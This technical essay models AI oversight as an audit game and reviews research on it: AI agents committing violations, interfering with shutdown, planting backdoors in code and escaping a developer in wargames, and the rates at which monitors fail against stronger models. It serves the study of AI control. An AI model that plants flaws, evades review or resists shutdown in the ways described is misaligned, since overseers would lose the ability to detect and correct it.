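This is the quantal response formula with a sum of fitted terms in place of λU. The constant b sets the baseline for a given model and environment, and each c is the effect of one feature of the surroundings. Six features were strategic, meaning they changed what an agent with goals of its own would gain or lose by misbehaving. They accounted for roughly half of the explained variation in behaviour. In AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a stated goal, or a conflict between the model's goals and those of the people around it, multiplied the odds of an unsanctioned action by about 1.5. Where either had a clear effect, that effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time.

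The feature closest to an audit was a hint that humans would review the model's actions, and its effects were weaker and less consistent. Suppose that in the audit game such a hint raised a model's estimate of the probability of detection from 0 to 20%, which lowers U by 1. At λ = 5, the odds of a violation should then fall by a factor of 148. If they fell only by a factor of 1.5, λ would be about 0.4, and an agent with that λ would commit a violation 23% of the time even if the company reviewed every change.

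That would be bad news for deterrence, but the calculation depends heavily on assumptions about what the models believed. The hint gave no probability of review and no penalty, and a model that ignored it may have doubted it or missed it. *Propensity Inference* raises the same problem with another weak feature, whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything. The researchers saw almost no misbehaviour in their first versions of the tests and had to redesign them to provoke it, so the size of the effects may not carry over to ordinary work.

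A companion post, *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, argues that researchers need explicit models of how an AI system makes decisions, because people who look at the same misbehaviour disagree about its cause. *Propensity Inference* gives the example of a model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown. The model may care little about self-preservation, or it may be reluctant to meddle with processes that people have set up. These explanations predict different behaviour when something other than a shutdown procedure threatens the model. Varying whether interference would work could help researchers distinguish between them, but counting more shutdowns would not.

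### Training a solver against an auditor

Training offers a more controlled test of incentives because the researchers set the rewards. In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, the solver can write code or abstain, and the auditor either lets the code pass or writes a test intended to make it fail. The researchers then run the code against their own tests to determine who was right.

They assigned values to the results: 1 for correct code that the auditor passes, 0.5 for an error it catches, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an error it misses. These values describe what the overseer wants. The two models are trained on separate rewards, which a controller picks from eight preset schemes. After each of 80 rounds of training, the controller estimates how well the current scheme has served the overseer and picks the next one, favouring schemes that have done well while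 still trying those with little evidence so far.

On held-out problems, 61.9% of the solver's responses were wrong answers at the start.

| Training method | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|
| Rewards chosen by the controller | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, default scheme | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards for correctness only | 60.8% |
| Solver trained without an auditor | 62.2% |

The results from the fixed schemes are more informative for the audit game. The solver's error rate barely changed under these schemes, even though the rewards were known exactly and it had 80 rounds to adapt to them. Knowing an agent's rewards in training therefore isn't enough to predict what it will do, and the software company doesn't even know the rewards.

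An error in this experiment also differs from a deliberate violation, because the solver may not know how to write correct code. It can choose whether to attempt a problem, and much of the improvement came from choosing better. On 400 problems from another benchmark, the controller-trained solver gave wrong answers 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% with fixed rewards for correctness. But it abstained so often that it solved fewer problems overall, and it scored worse on the overseer's values than the original, untrained model. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a balance between attempting and abstaining that suited the training problems but not the new ones. In another variant, a solver trained alone with a reward for abstaining ended up abstaining almost every time.

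Each method had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" narrowly, to mean a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely, without suggesting that the model thinks about rewards. In this sense, a model can learn to respond to audits only while training continues. The software company's agent has usually finished training before the company sets its audit policy. If the company doubles its audits, the agent will commit fewer violations only if it learns of the change and its earlier training has disposed it to respond to such changes.

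## Fitting an oversight game to contests between models

An overseer who can't predict whether an agent will misbehave can still estimate how often it would succeed if it tried, and how that would change with a more capable agent. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. They fitted lines to the results and extended them to adversaries stronger than any they had tested. As in the worst-case audit game, the adversary always attacks, so there are no payoffs to guess and no predicted violation rate.

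### Win rates and two ratings per model

Each of the fourteen language models played as the overseer against every model, including itself, as the adversary. The results fill a table with a row for each overseer and a column for each adversary. Each of the 196 cells holds the share of games that the overseer won.

Engels and colleagues summarise this table with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. Each model gets two ratings, one as an overseer (G) and one as an adversary (H), because a model that deceives well may be poor at spotting deception. The overseer's chance of winning is

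1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If its rating is 200 points lower than the adversary's, it wins 24% of the time. If its rating is 400 points lower, the power of ten equals 10, so it wins 1 game in 11, or 9.1%. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding the same number to every rating doesn't change the predictions.

The Elo formula is the same logistic curve as quantal response, but here it gives a player's chance of winning, not its chance of choosing an action. It is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests in which a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that an Elo rating is a Bradley-Terry strength on a logarithmic scale.

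Engels and colleagues chose the ratings that made the observed win rates most likely. There are 28 ratings for 196 win rates, so the ratings can reproduce all the win rates only if these follow a regular pattern. Suppose overseer A beats adversary X 50% of the time and adversary Y 24% of the time, while overseer B beats X 76% of the time. Y must then be rated 200 points above X, and B 200 points above A, so B should beat Y half the time. If B beats Y only 20% of the time, no set of ratings fits all four results.

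The software company could use such ratings to plan for an upgrade to its agent. Its 50 ranked reviews catch 40% of violations, so its oversight is rated about 70 points below the agent. If the company switched to an agent rated 100 points higher as an adversary and changed nothing else, the detection probability would fall to 27%. With an agent rated 170 points higher than the current one, it would fall to 20%, the deterrence threshold in the example. But the company can't measure a new agent's rating before it has the agent, so it would have to predict the rating from something else.

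### From general ability to skill at the game

Engels and colleagues predict a model's ratings from its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They treat this score as a measure of general ability. The score is also an Elo rating, so a model 400 points above another should win about 91% of the votes between them.

They expect the link between general ability and skill at a particular game to have three parts. Below some level, a model can't follow the rules, and small improvements make no difference. In the middle range, skill rises with ability, which they approximate with a straight line. The slope of this line is the number of rating points a model gains at the game for each point of general ability. At the top, the model already plays as well as anyone can, so its rating stops rising.

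A game may not show all three parts, because the tested models may all be in the middle range. Engels and colleagues therefore compared a straight line with versions that had a plateau at the bottom, the top or both. They chose between them with the Akaike information criterion, which favors a close fit and penalizes each extra parameter. Adding a plateau improves the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1.

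They checked the three-part shape on a game that has nothing to do with oversight. In Counting-to-21, two players take turns counting up from 1, saying one to four numbers each turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then ending each turn on 6, 11, 16 and 21. The language models wrote programs that played the game against each other. Weak models often wrote programs that broke the rules, stronger ones did better, and the strongest had all reached a plateau. On that plateau, the first player's ratings were higher than the second player's, as expected given the first player's winning strategy.

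This is good evidence that the shape can occur, since Engels and colleagues knew beforehand what perfect play looked like. But the plateau also shows that it is risky to use the fitted lines for prediction, because someone who had tested only models in the middle range would have drawn a straight line and expected ratings to keep rising.

### The four oversight games

The oversight games differ in what the overseer has to do. In Mafia, the overseers are five villagers who talk and vote to identify the one secret member of the Mafia among them, while the Mafia eliminates a villager each night. In Debate, two copies of the adversary argue opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the overseer judges which answer is correct without seeing the source material. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for planted flaws in programs. Wargames is a story about an AI system that tries to escape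 from its developer. Each side submits five actions for every simulated month, and a narrator decides what happens and who wins.

The slopes for the two sides differ between games.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Adversary's rating as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster than the adversary's | Rises |
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat |
| Backdoor Code | Rises, from a higher start | Rises faster than the overseer's |
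| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat, or rises slowly |

The last entry is uncertain because Engels and colleagues describe the result in two ways. Their paper treats the adversary's skill in Wargames as mostly constant, while their summary post, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that it increases with general ability, though the trend is much less clean than the overseer's.

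The steeper slope for overseers in three of the games is encouraging, because it means the overseer's chances improve when both sides gain the same amount of general ability. The post recommends looking for oversight methods that have this property and give the overseer a head start. It is less clear how far the slopes apply outside these games. Engels and colleagues tried Mafia only with five villagers and one Mafia member, and they expect that other numbers could change the slopes. Their main Debate results come from 20 questions, and repeating debates on them gives little evidence of how judges would do on other questions. The narrator in Wargames was always Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was also one of the competing models, and a plan the narrator accepts might not work on a real computer system.

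Backdoor Code is the only game where adversaries gained faster than overseers. An adversary wins this game only if its output works and the overseer fails to spot it. Stronger adversaries won more because more of their outputs worked, but their working outputs were no harder to spot than those of weaker adversaries.

For example, suppose the overseer misses half of the outputs that work, and a better adversary raises the share that work from 20% to 60%. The adversary's win rate rises from 10% to 30%, and its rating against that overseer rises by about 234 points, even though the miss rate is still 50%. If every output worked, the adversary would win half its games and its rating would rise by about another 147 points. After that, it could improve only by getting better at hiding.

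The summary post suggests that a future model could be better as an adversary than as an overseer in this game if its skill keeps rising. That could happen, but the trend so far comes from a source of improvement that runs out. Also, every adversary that fails on its own counts as a win for the overseer, so the software company couldn't use the win rate to estimate how many working violations its monitor catches.

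### Overseeing a stronger model in several steps

When the gap between overseer and adversary is too wide for direct oversight, oversight might proceed in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the check succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and checks the next one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight.

Suppose the target is Δ points above the first overseer in general ability, and the overseer divides the gap into n equal steps. Number the steps from 0 to n − 1. At step j, the overseer is jΔ/n points above the starting level and the adversary is (j + 1)Δ/n points above it. The fitted lines turn these abilities into game ratings, and the Elo formula turns the ratings into a success probability pⱼ. Every step has to succeed, so if the steps are independent, the probability that the whole chain succeeds is

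P(n) = p₀ × p₁ × … × pₙ₋₁.

The product has a simple form when both slopes equal 1. If the overseer has an advantage of a points against an adversary of the same general ability, the adversary leads by Δ/n − a at every step, and

P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((Δ/n − a)/400))]ⁿ.

More steps make each check easier but add further chances to fail. With a general gap of 400 points, the results are:

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
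|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| 800 | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |

Extra steps help only when the game favours the overseer, and the gain at this gap is modest. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best when neither side has an advantage. As the overseer's advantage grows, the best number of steps approaches Δ × 2.303/400, which is about 2.3 for a gap Δ of 400 points and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500. Extra steps can help much more at such wide gaps. In some of their calculations, nesting raised the overseer's odds of success from about 1:20 to 20:1.

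They then applied the product to each oversight game, with the fitted slopes and the best number of steps. The abstract of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives the estimated success rates for a gap of 400 points:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

In Debate, a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Debate appears to be by far the safest game, but its estimate is less than two percentage points better than guessing, so the table doesn't show that Debate handles a capability gap five times as well as Wargames does.

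All four rates are far below what people accept from other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues cite a US standard that limits core damage in nuclear reactors to less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The overseer's rating would have to be 1,600 points higher than the adversary's for a single contest to fail only once in 10,000 games.

### Beyond the tested models

Engels and colleagues fit both the ratings and the slopes to the contest results. Counting-to-21 provides a separate check on the shape of the link, but it can't confirm the slopes for Mafia or Wargames, because each game has its own slopes. The paper also reports how closely the lines follow the ratings in each oversight game, but this measures fit to the same results used to set the lines. The success rates at a gap of 400 points are extrapolations.

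The tested models ranged from 1103 points on Chatbot Arena (Llama 3.2 3B) to 1377 (a version of GPT-4o), a spread of 274 points, so no contest had a gap of 400. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 doesn't keep the chain within the tested range, because the last adversary is still 400 points above the first overseer. Even if the first overseer were the weakest tested model, the last adversary would be at 1503, which is 126 points above the strongest. A company would more likely start with the strongest model it trusts, which would put most or all of the chain outside the tested range.

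The study didn't run any chains either. Each contest was a single step, and the product is calculated from those steps.

Errors in a slope matter more as the gap widens. Suppose the two sides start with equal ratings, the overseer stays the same, and the adversary's rating rises by 0.5 points for each point of general ability it gains. The overseer then wins 24% of the time at a general gap of 400 and 5.3% at a gap of 1,000. If the true slope is 0.7, those figures fall to 17% and 1.7%. The summary post reports that success falls quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, which is nearly four times the range of the tested models. The decline is plausible, but its speed depends on slopes that nobody has measured at gaps that large.

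The calculation also assumes that both sides keep improving. If overseers plateau first, the true rates are lower than the estimates, and if adversaries plateau first, they are higher. Reporting the results to a tenth of a percentage point therefore suggests more precision than the method has. An earlier version of the paper gave 51.4% for Debate and 9.8% for Wargames, but we can learn little about the extrapolation error from such small revisions, because both versions extended the lines in the same way.

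New contests with stronger models would test the slopes directly. None of the models in AISI's 2026 cheating tests was among the original 14. Two papers from May 2026 build on this research but don't repeat the contests, so their citations of it don't independently support the slopes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) restates the finding that Debate had the highest success rate, but it studies debate as a source of training rewards and uses a different format, in which one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the work as a study of how oversight scales and describes its method as complementary.

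Engels and colleagues hope the same calculation, applied to more realistic games, will one day estimate the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. That would require the assumptions behind the ratings to hold much more closely than they do in Mafia.

### One number for each role

Giving each model a single rating assumes that a better adversary has higher odds of winning against every overseer, by the same factor. This assumption fails when overseers miss different kinds of attack. For example, an adversary with only one trick could beat a strong overseer that never detects that trick and lose to a weak one that always does.

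Even chess programs can violate the assumption. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) reports matches between versions of Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength. The setting labelled 2000 won all 200 games against the lowest setting. The setting labelled 2500 scored 93.8% against 2000, so it should have beaten the lowest setting almost every time, but it scored only 93.9% over 400 games and lost 18 of them.

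The conflict is easy to underestimate because a perfect score gives only a minimum for the rating difference. By the rule of three, 200 wins in 200 games are compatible with a true loss rate of up to 1.5%, which puts 2000 at least 727 points above the lowest setting. The match between 2500 and 2000 adds about 470 more. With a gap of nearly 1,200 points, 2500 should score about 99.9% against the lowest setting, but it lost far more often than that. The researchers could not identify the cause.

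These were versions of one program playing a game with fixed rules, so different language models playing Mafia might well fit a single scale less closely. Engels and colleagues show the win rate for every pair of models, so readers can look for pairs whose results the ratings predict badly. The ratings could fit general ability well even if they predict some pairs badly, because each rating averages over a model's opponents.

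### What happens between the steps

The product formula also assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence could make errors either compound or shrink. If two steps each succeed 76% of the time, the chain succeeds 58% of the time when they are independent, 76% when they always fail together, and 52% when they never fail together. For four steps at 85% each, the corresponding rates are 52%, 85% and 40%.

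The outcomes of contests between language models can depend on each other in practice. In *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which models compete at programming over 15-round tournaments, the number of rounds each player won showed that the rounds were not independent. The same players met in every round of a tournament, whereas a chain of overseers has a new pair at each step, so the dependence could be quite different.

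A more basic gap in the chain is that catching an adversary, as the villagers do when they vote out the Mafia, doesn't make it trustworthy. The next step needs a stronger model that the overseer has good reason to trust. If the software company's monitor catches a new agent planting a flaw, the company should withdraw the agent, but it would then have nothing to check the next one with. The product assumes that winning a contest also produces a trusted overseer, which the experiments don't test.

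### Adversaries following instructions

The adversaries in the contests were ordinary models prompted to deceive. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models to behave adversarially, but they could not retrain many of the 14, which were proprietary. They warn that prompting may understate what truly adversarial models could do, so the ratings, like any red team's results, give only a lower bound on the adversary's skill. The slopes could be too high or too low, depending on whether training would help strong models more than weak ones.

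A model's willingness to play its role also affects the results. Claude 3.5 Haiku often refused to take part in Wargames, so Engels and colleagues left it out of that game. A model that half-heartedly follows an instruction to deceive gets a low rating as an adversary, and the rating doesn't show whether it lacked skill or willingness.

The overseers also had instructions. Villagers in Mafia are told that exactly one of the six players is an adversary and that opponents may be clever deceivers. At the software company, only one change in a thousand contains a violation. An overseer that suspects everybody may do well in the game but flood the company's reviewers with false alarms.

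### A chat ranking as a measure of ability

Engels and colleagues regard Chatbot Arena scores as a reasonably reliable but imperfect proxy for general ability. The scores reflect what people like in an answer, and some models may please voters without being more capable. The researchers attribute a few outliers in Counting-to-21 to this.

Random error of this kind makes fitted slopes too shallow. If a quarter of the variation in scores came from style unrelated to skill at the game, a true slope of 1 would appear as about 0.75. The fitted line could still predict well for models that differ in the same mixture of style and ability. But a new generation of models may be ahead mainly in ability, in which case a 400-point gap in scores would raise an adversary's rating by nearly 400 points instead of the predicted 300. The software company could reduce this error by replacing the chat ranking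 with a test closer to its agent's work, such as a set of programming tasks, and refitting the lines.

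## Which parameters the data can fix

Data *identify* a parameter if different values of it would produce different data. In the contests that Engels and colleagues ran, the predicted win rates depend only on the differences between ratings, so the contests identify those differences but not the levels of the ratings.

A parameter is unidentified when two of its values predict exactly the same data. More data of the same kind will narrow the wide confidence interval of an imprecise estimate, but it can't distinguish between those two values. To choose between them, the overseer needs a different kind of observation or an assumption.

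The software company's inputs to the audit game fall into four groups.

| Input | Status | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, cost of an audit | Measured | Running the monitor on ordinary changes and timing the reviewers |
| Attack success rate | Bounded | A red team's best result, which is a lower limit on what the agent could achieve |
| Violation rate | Inferred | The number of violations caught, divided by an estimate of the detection probability |
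| The agent's gain and penalty, the size of harms | Stipulated | The modeller's judgement |

Some inputs fit the table only roughly. The company can measure audit accuracy by testing its reviewers on planted violations, but only for violations like the planted ones. It can price an hour's outage from its accounts, but it has no records from which to price a kind of leak that has never happened. Agarwal and colleagues say that the values they gave to outcomes are more a ranking than a set of magnitudes, but their controller averages those values, which treats them as magnitudes.

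### Five undetected violations or eighty

Suppose the company catches 20 violations in a month of 10,000 changes. At least two explanations fit.

| | Rare violations, good detection | Common violations, poor detection |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate (v) | 0.25% | 1% |
| Violations committed | 25 | 100 |
| Detection probability (d) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Violations caught | 20 | 20 |
| Violations undetected | 5 | 80 |

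If every violation has the same chance of being caught, the number caught depends on v and d only through their product, which is 0.2% in both columns. With ten years of such months, the company could estimate the product to within about 4%, but it still couldn't tell whether it was missing 5 violations a month or 80.

Trends are ambiguous in the same way. If the company catches 40 violations the next month, the agent may be misbehaving twice as often or the monitor may have become twice as good at finding violations.

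Thorough audits of 1,000 randomly chosen changes can separate the two explanations, because the share of violations in a random sample doesn't depend on how well the monitor works. The company should expect to find 2.5 violations if v is 0.25% and 10 if v is 1%. If it concludes that v is 1% whenever it finds six or more, it will be wrong about 4% of the time when v is 0.25% and about 7% of the time when v is 1%.

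This works well because there are only two candidates. If the company instead considers every possible rate and finds five violations, the 95% confidence interval for v runs from 0.16% to 1.2%, which includes both candidates. A thousand audits would also use up its budget of 50 reviews a month for 20 months, during which the agent's behaviour could change.

### When the audits miss violations too

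If the reviewers recognise 80% of the violations they read, the expected finds fall from 2.5 to 2 and from 10 to 8. The company can correct for this by dividing by 0.8, but only if it knows the reviewers' accuracy. Otherwise, random audits identify only v × r, the product of the violation rate v and the audit accuracy r. An average of 2.5 finds per 1,000 audits fits both a violation rate of 0.25% with perfect reviewers and a rate of 1% with reviewers who recognise one violation in four.

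The company can still estimate h, the share of violations that the monitor sends to a reviewer, without knowing r. The ordinary system catches violations in v × h × r of all changes, and random audits find them in v × r of audited changes, so dividing the first rate by the second gives h. If the ordinary system catches 2 violations per 1,000 changes and random audits find 8 per 1,000 audited changes, the monitor is sending a quarter of violations to reviewers. This assumes that reviewers are equally accurate in both cases, although they may look harder at a change they know the monitor has flagged.

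The company could estimate r by having two engineers separately review the same random changes. Suppose each finds 10 violations, and 8 are the same. The second engineer found 8 of the first one's 10, which suggests that each catches about 80% of violations and that there are about 12.5 in total. The calculation relies on the engineers' mistakes being unrelated. If some violations are so well disguised that neither engineer could recognise them, the estimated total is too low.

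### How tax authorities estimate evasion

Tax authorities face the same two unknowns. The working paper *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (2020), from the UK tax authority HMRC, distinguishes what HMRC missed in the cases it didn't audit from what it missed in the cases it did. Auditing a random sample helps HMRC estimate what it missed in the unaudited cases.

Audits targeted at the most suspicious returns are poor evidence about the rest. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, compared ways of choosing audits using records from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). They treated several years of random audits, with over 10,000 returns a year, as the whole population. They used each method to select 600 returns and to estimate the average under-reporting across all returns, and repeated this on 20 subsets of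 the data.

| Method | Under-reported tax found | Bias in the estimate | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted under-reporting | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| The same, with about 10% chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| All chosen at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Purely targeted audits found more than three times as much money as random ones, but their estimate of the average was consistently wrong. Every method began with two years of fully random audits, which gave the targeted audits an advantage that a real authority might lack.

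Adaptive bin sampling, which Henderson and colleagues invented, gives riskier tax returns a higher chance of an audit but gives every return a known chance above zero. It weights each result by the inverse of that chance, which removes the bias but can make any single estimate very noisy. The software company could similarly read the 30 most suspicious changes and a random 20 of the other 9,970. Each violation found among those 20 would count as about 500, so finding just one would raise the estimate from almost none to hundreds.

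The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) checks a random sample of tax returns from people who earn mainly wages, a population of 12.7 million. Its *Latest estimate and trends for the individuals not in business tax gap* draws on 1,090 cases over two tax years, sampled from every income band to represent the whole population. Officials cleared 300 returns by matching them against third-party data and reviewed the other 790 by hand. They adjusted 69% of the 1,090 returns, often by small amounts. From this and some other data, the ATO estimates that 7% of the tax due from this group, or A$16 billion, goes unpaid, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.6% to 8.3%.

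Random audits suit tax returns much better than they suit the software company, because tax errors are so common. At a violation rate of 0.1%, five random reviews a month with 80% accuracy would find one violation about every 21 years.

The ATO also has to estimate what its auditors missed. ATO's *Methodology for estimating the individuals not in business income gap* puts this at A$5.2 billion, or 29% of the A$17.7 billion gap before corrective action. Most of it is hidden wages, such as cash payments, which are hard to find even in a random audit. For other errors, the ATO uses the midpoint of a range of international figures. Its estimate of the gap for 2017–18 has risen from 5.6% to 6.8% over successive releases, partly because it twice raised its allowance for hidden wages. That 1.2-point rise is nearly as large as the margin of error in the latest estimate.

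In other programmes the correction is even larger and less certain. For businesses taxed through Self Assessment, such as sole traders, HMRC multiplied the under-reporting it found by 1.908, with a range from 1 to 3.075. This implies that its auditors found about 52% of the missing tax, though the true share could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. The multiplier was based on American data from the late 1970s and early 1980s. For some other groups, HMRC asked panels of experienced auditors for their judgement.

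The IRS compares its examiners and estimates what the best one would have found. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, this correction raises estimated under-reporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. IRS officials told GAO that the correction is hard to check because they can't audit the same taxpayer twice. The software company can check such a correction more easily because it can review the same change as often as it likes.

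But even the best examiner may not know what to look for. In an IRS pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally identified different potential problems from those that the usual examiners found in the same returns. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) reports that random audits of individuals for 2006–2013 missed offshore evasion almost entirely and usually didn't examine the businesses that taxpayers owned. As a result, the richest taxpayers looked the most honest. The audits found that the top 0.01% left less than 1% of their income unreported, compared with 4% to 5% for most income groups. A separate random audit of one common type of private business found about 20% of net income unreported. Guyton and colleagues blame the procedures of the time and don't consider the failure inherent in random audits. An overseer of AI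 could similarly conclude, wrongly, that its most capable agent is also its best behaved.

### The Lucas critique

Suppose the company knows that v is 0.25% and d is 0.8, and wants to save money by halving d to 0.4. If v stays the same, the agent will still commit 25 violations a month, but 15 of them will go undetected instead of 5.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that forecasts of a new policy's effects are unreliable when they are based on relationships in past data. Those relationships partly reflect how people responded to the policy of the time, so a new policy can change them. This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

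The quantal response model shows how large the error can be. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, an agent with λ = 2 commits violations in 0.25% of changes when d is 0.8, which matches the rate the company observed. When d is 0.4, its violation rate is 11.9%. The company would have about 1,190 violations a month and miss about 715 of them instead of 15. An agent that ignores audits and one that responds strongly to them can produce the same violation rate as long as the policy stays the same.

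Tax data suggest why this matters. GAO reports that Americans misreport about 1% of income when employers or others also report most of it to the IRS, and about 55% when others report little or none of it. Employers' reports are probably one reason the first rate is so low, but a government that saw only that rate might decide that wage earners were simply honest and that the reports were unnecessary.

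The detection probability can respond to policy too. Guyton and colleagues propose a model in which taxpayers can pay a fixed cost to make their evasion harder to detect. High earners have more to gain from paying it, partly because the IRS audits them more often. If an AI agent did the same, doubling the audits would less than double d, and the accuracy the company measured under the old policy would be too high for the new one.

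Economists often respond to the critique by looking for parameters that should stay the same when policy changes, such as preferences. In the audit game these would be the agent's payoffs and λ, but data from one policy can't identify them. Data from two policies can do better. Under quantal response, the log-odds of a violation are

ln(v / (1 − v)) = λg − λ(g + p)d.

This is a straight line in d, so the violation rates at two detection probabilities are enough to fix it. The rates of 0.25% at d = 0.8 and 11.9% at d = 0.4 give log-odds of about −6 and −2, so λg = 2 and λ(g + p) = 10. The company still can't separate λ from the size of the payoffs, but it can work out that the penalty is four times the gain and that the agent is indifferent at d = 2/10, the 20% threshold from the example.

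The company could get such data by varying the review rate between projects and telling the agent which rate applies. Lowering the rate risks hundreds of undetected violations. Raising it is safer but makes violations rarer and harder to count. The calculation also assumes that the agent believes what it is told, that it doesn't change how it hides violations, and that quantal response describes its behavior.

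### Choosing an audit policy when d is uncertain

The company will often have to act before it can settle such questions. Manski makes this point about the police in *Search Profiling with Partial Knowledge of Deterrence*. They have to decide whom to search even though it is hard to learn how searches affect crime. Data and credible assumptions may still narrow a parameter to a range, which economists call partial identification.

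A rough estimate of d can be enough to decide whether to audit more of the changes that nobody has read. Suppose tests with planted violations show only that d lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If the company has caught 20 violations, then between 5 and 80 went undetected. Suppose also that an extra audit costs 1 and recognises 80% of violations, each undetected violation does harm of 100, and the agent's behaviour stays the same. An extra random audit then prevents harm worth 0.04 on average if 5 violations went undetected and 0.64 if 80 did. Both are less than the audit's cost, so the company shouldn't do it. The decision would change only if d were below about 0.14.

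If each violation does harm of 1,000, the answer depends on d. The table gives the sum of the cost of the extra audits and the remaining harm. Regret is how much this sum exceeds the sum under the best choice for the true value of d.

| Share of unread changes audited | Cost if d = 0.8 | Cost if d = 0.2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 80,000 | 54,000 |
| Half | 8,000 | 53,000 | 27,000 |
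| 90% | 10,400 | 31,400 | 5,400 |
| All | 11,000 | 26,000 | 6,000 |

A company can minimize its worst-case cost by auditing everything, or limit its regret by auditing 90%, without having to say how likely each value of d is. It can do better than both policies by first auditing 1,000 unread changes at random and continuing only if it finds at least three violations. This reduces the largest regret to about 2,200, because the sample usually shows which value of d is closer to the truth.

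This helps only if the range for d is credible. If the planted violations were easier to catch than the agent's own, d could be below 0.2, and the company's worst case would be too optimistic.

### What a gain or penalty could mean for an AI system

A fine takes money that a person would rather keep, but it is less clear what an AI system loses when a company catches it. The penalty could be a training update that makes the behaviour less likely, although that doesn't apply to an agent whose training has finished. The company could instead withdraw the agent from use, but this is a penalty only if it frustrates one of the agent's aims, and it wouldn't if those aims end with the current task and the withdrawal comes afterwards.

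A modeller can treat payoffs purely as a description of behaviour. A penalty four times the gain then means only that the violation rate varies with d in a certain way and reaches 50% when d is 20%. This ratio can in principle be measured, but it doesn't explain why the agent responds as it does, so there is little reason to expect it to hold after the agent has been retrained or for a different kind of violation.

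Setting the rewards in training doesn't fully solve the problem. Agarwal and colleagues assume an extra gain from misbehaving, which may come from earlier training and can change over time. They also point out that whoever oversees the training sees only samples of behaviour, not how the underlying probabilities respond to rewards.

Several conclusions require no model of the agent's payoffs. For example, random audits can measure how often an agent commits violations under the current policy. The ATO's *Small business random enquiry program findings* describes audits of 2,024 small businesses, of which 37% had made honest mistakes and 7% were deliberately evading tax. The evaders accounted for about 54% of the missing revenue. A higher penalty would probably affect the two groups very differently, but the auditors could measure the errors of both without knowing how either would respond.

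The worst-case division of audits between the payment code and the login code also holds, since it depends only on the ratio of the two harms and the accuracy of the audit. If both harms were ten times as large, the company would still audit the payment code 71% of the time.

The mixed-equilibrium violation rate, c/(rL), doesn't depend on the size of the gain or the penalty, but the formula assumes that the agent gains from undetected violations and that enough auditing would deter it. The formula doesn't apply to an agent that breaks a rule by misunderstanding it.

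The audit share needed for deterrence, g/(r(g + p)), depends on the size of the payoffs. So does any forecast of how a strategic agent's violation rate would change under a new policy. To get either one, the company has to assume values for the payoffs or change its policy and measure the response.

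## Whether partial calibration makes the model testable

The software company has measured some of the numbers in its audit game and assumed the rest. It could still argue that the model is testable, from four premises:

1. With its parameters fixed, the game implies results that the company can observe.
2. The company can fix those parameters without using the results.
3. The adversary in the test represents the real one or is at least as dangerous.
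4. A failed prediction would count against the model.

These premises are much more plausible for the part of the model about detection than for the part about how the agent chooses.

### What the game rules out

A game with every parameter fixed makes definite predictions, but the company has only guessed the penalty. At a detection probability of 40%, a perfectly rational agent refrains if the penalty is more than 1.5 times the gain and violates every time if it is less. If the company can only place the ratio of penalty to gain between 1 and 10, its model allows both outcomes. Under quantal response, the model also allows every rate in between, so no single violation rate could count against it.

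The model does rule out some patterns across several policies. Whatever the payoffs, an agent that knows the detection probability shouldn't violate more often when that probability rises. Quantal response is more specific. It makes the log-odds of a violation linear in the detection probability, so the violation rates at two detection probabilities determine the rate at any third. If the agent violates in 0.25% of changes at a detection probability of 0.8 and in 11.9% at 0.4, the model predicts 1.8% at 0.6. If the rate instead fell evenly as detection rose, it would be 6.1%. In a month of 10,000 changes at a detection probability of 0.6, the company would catch about 108 violations at the 1.8% rate and 365 at the 6.1% rate, so it could easily tell them apart.

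### Keeping the test data separate

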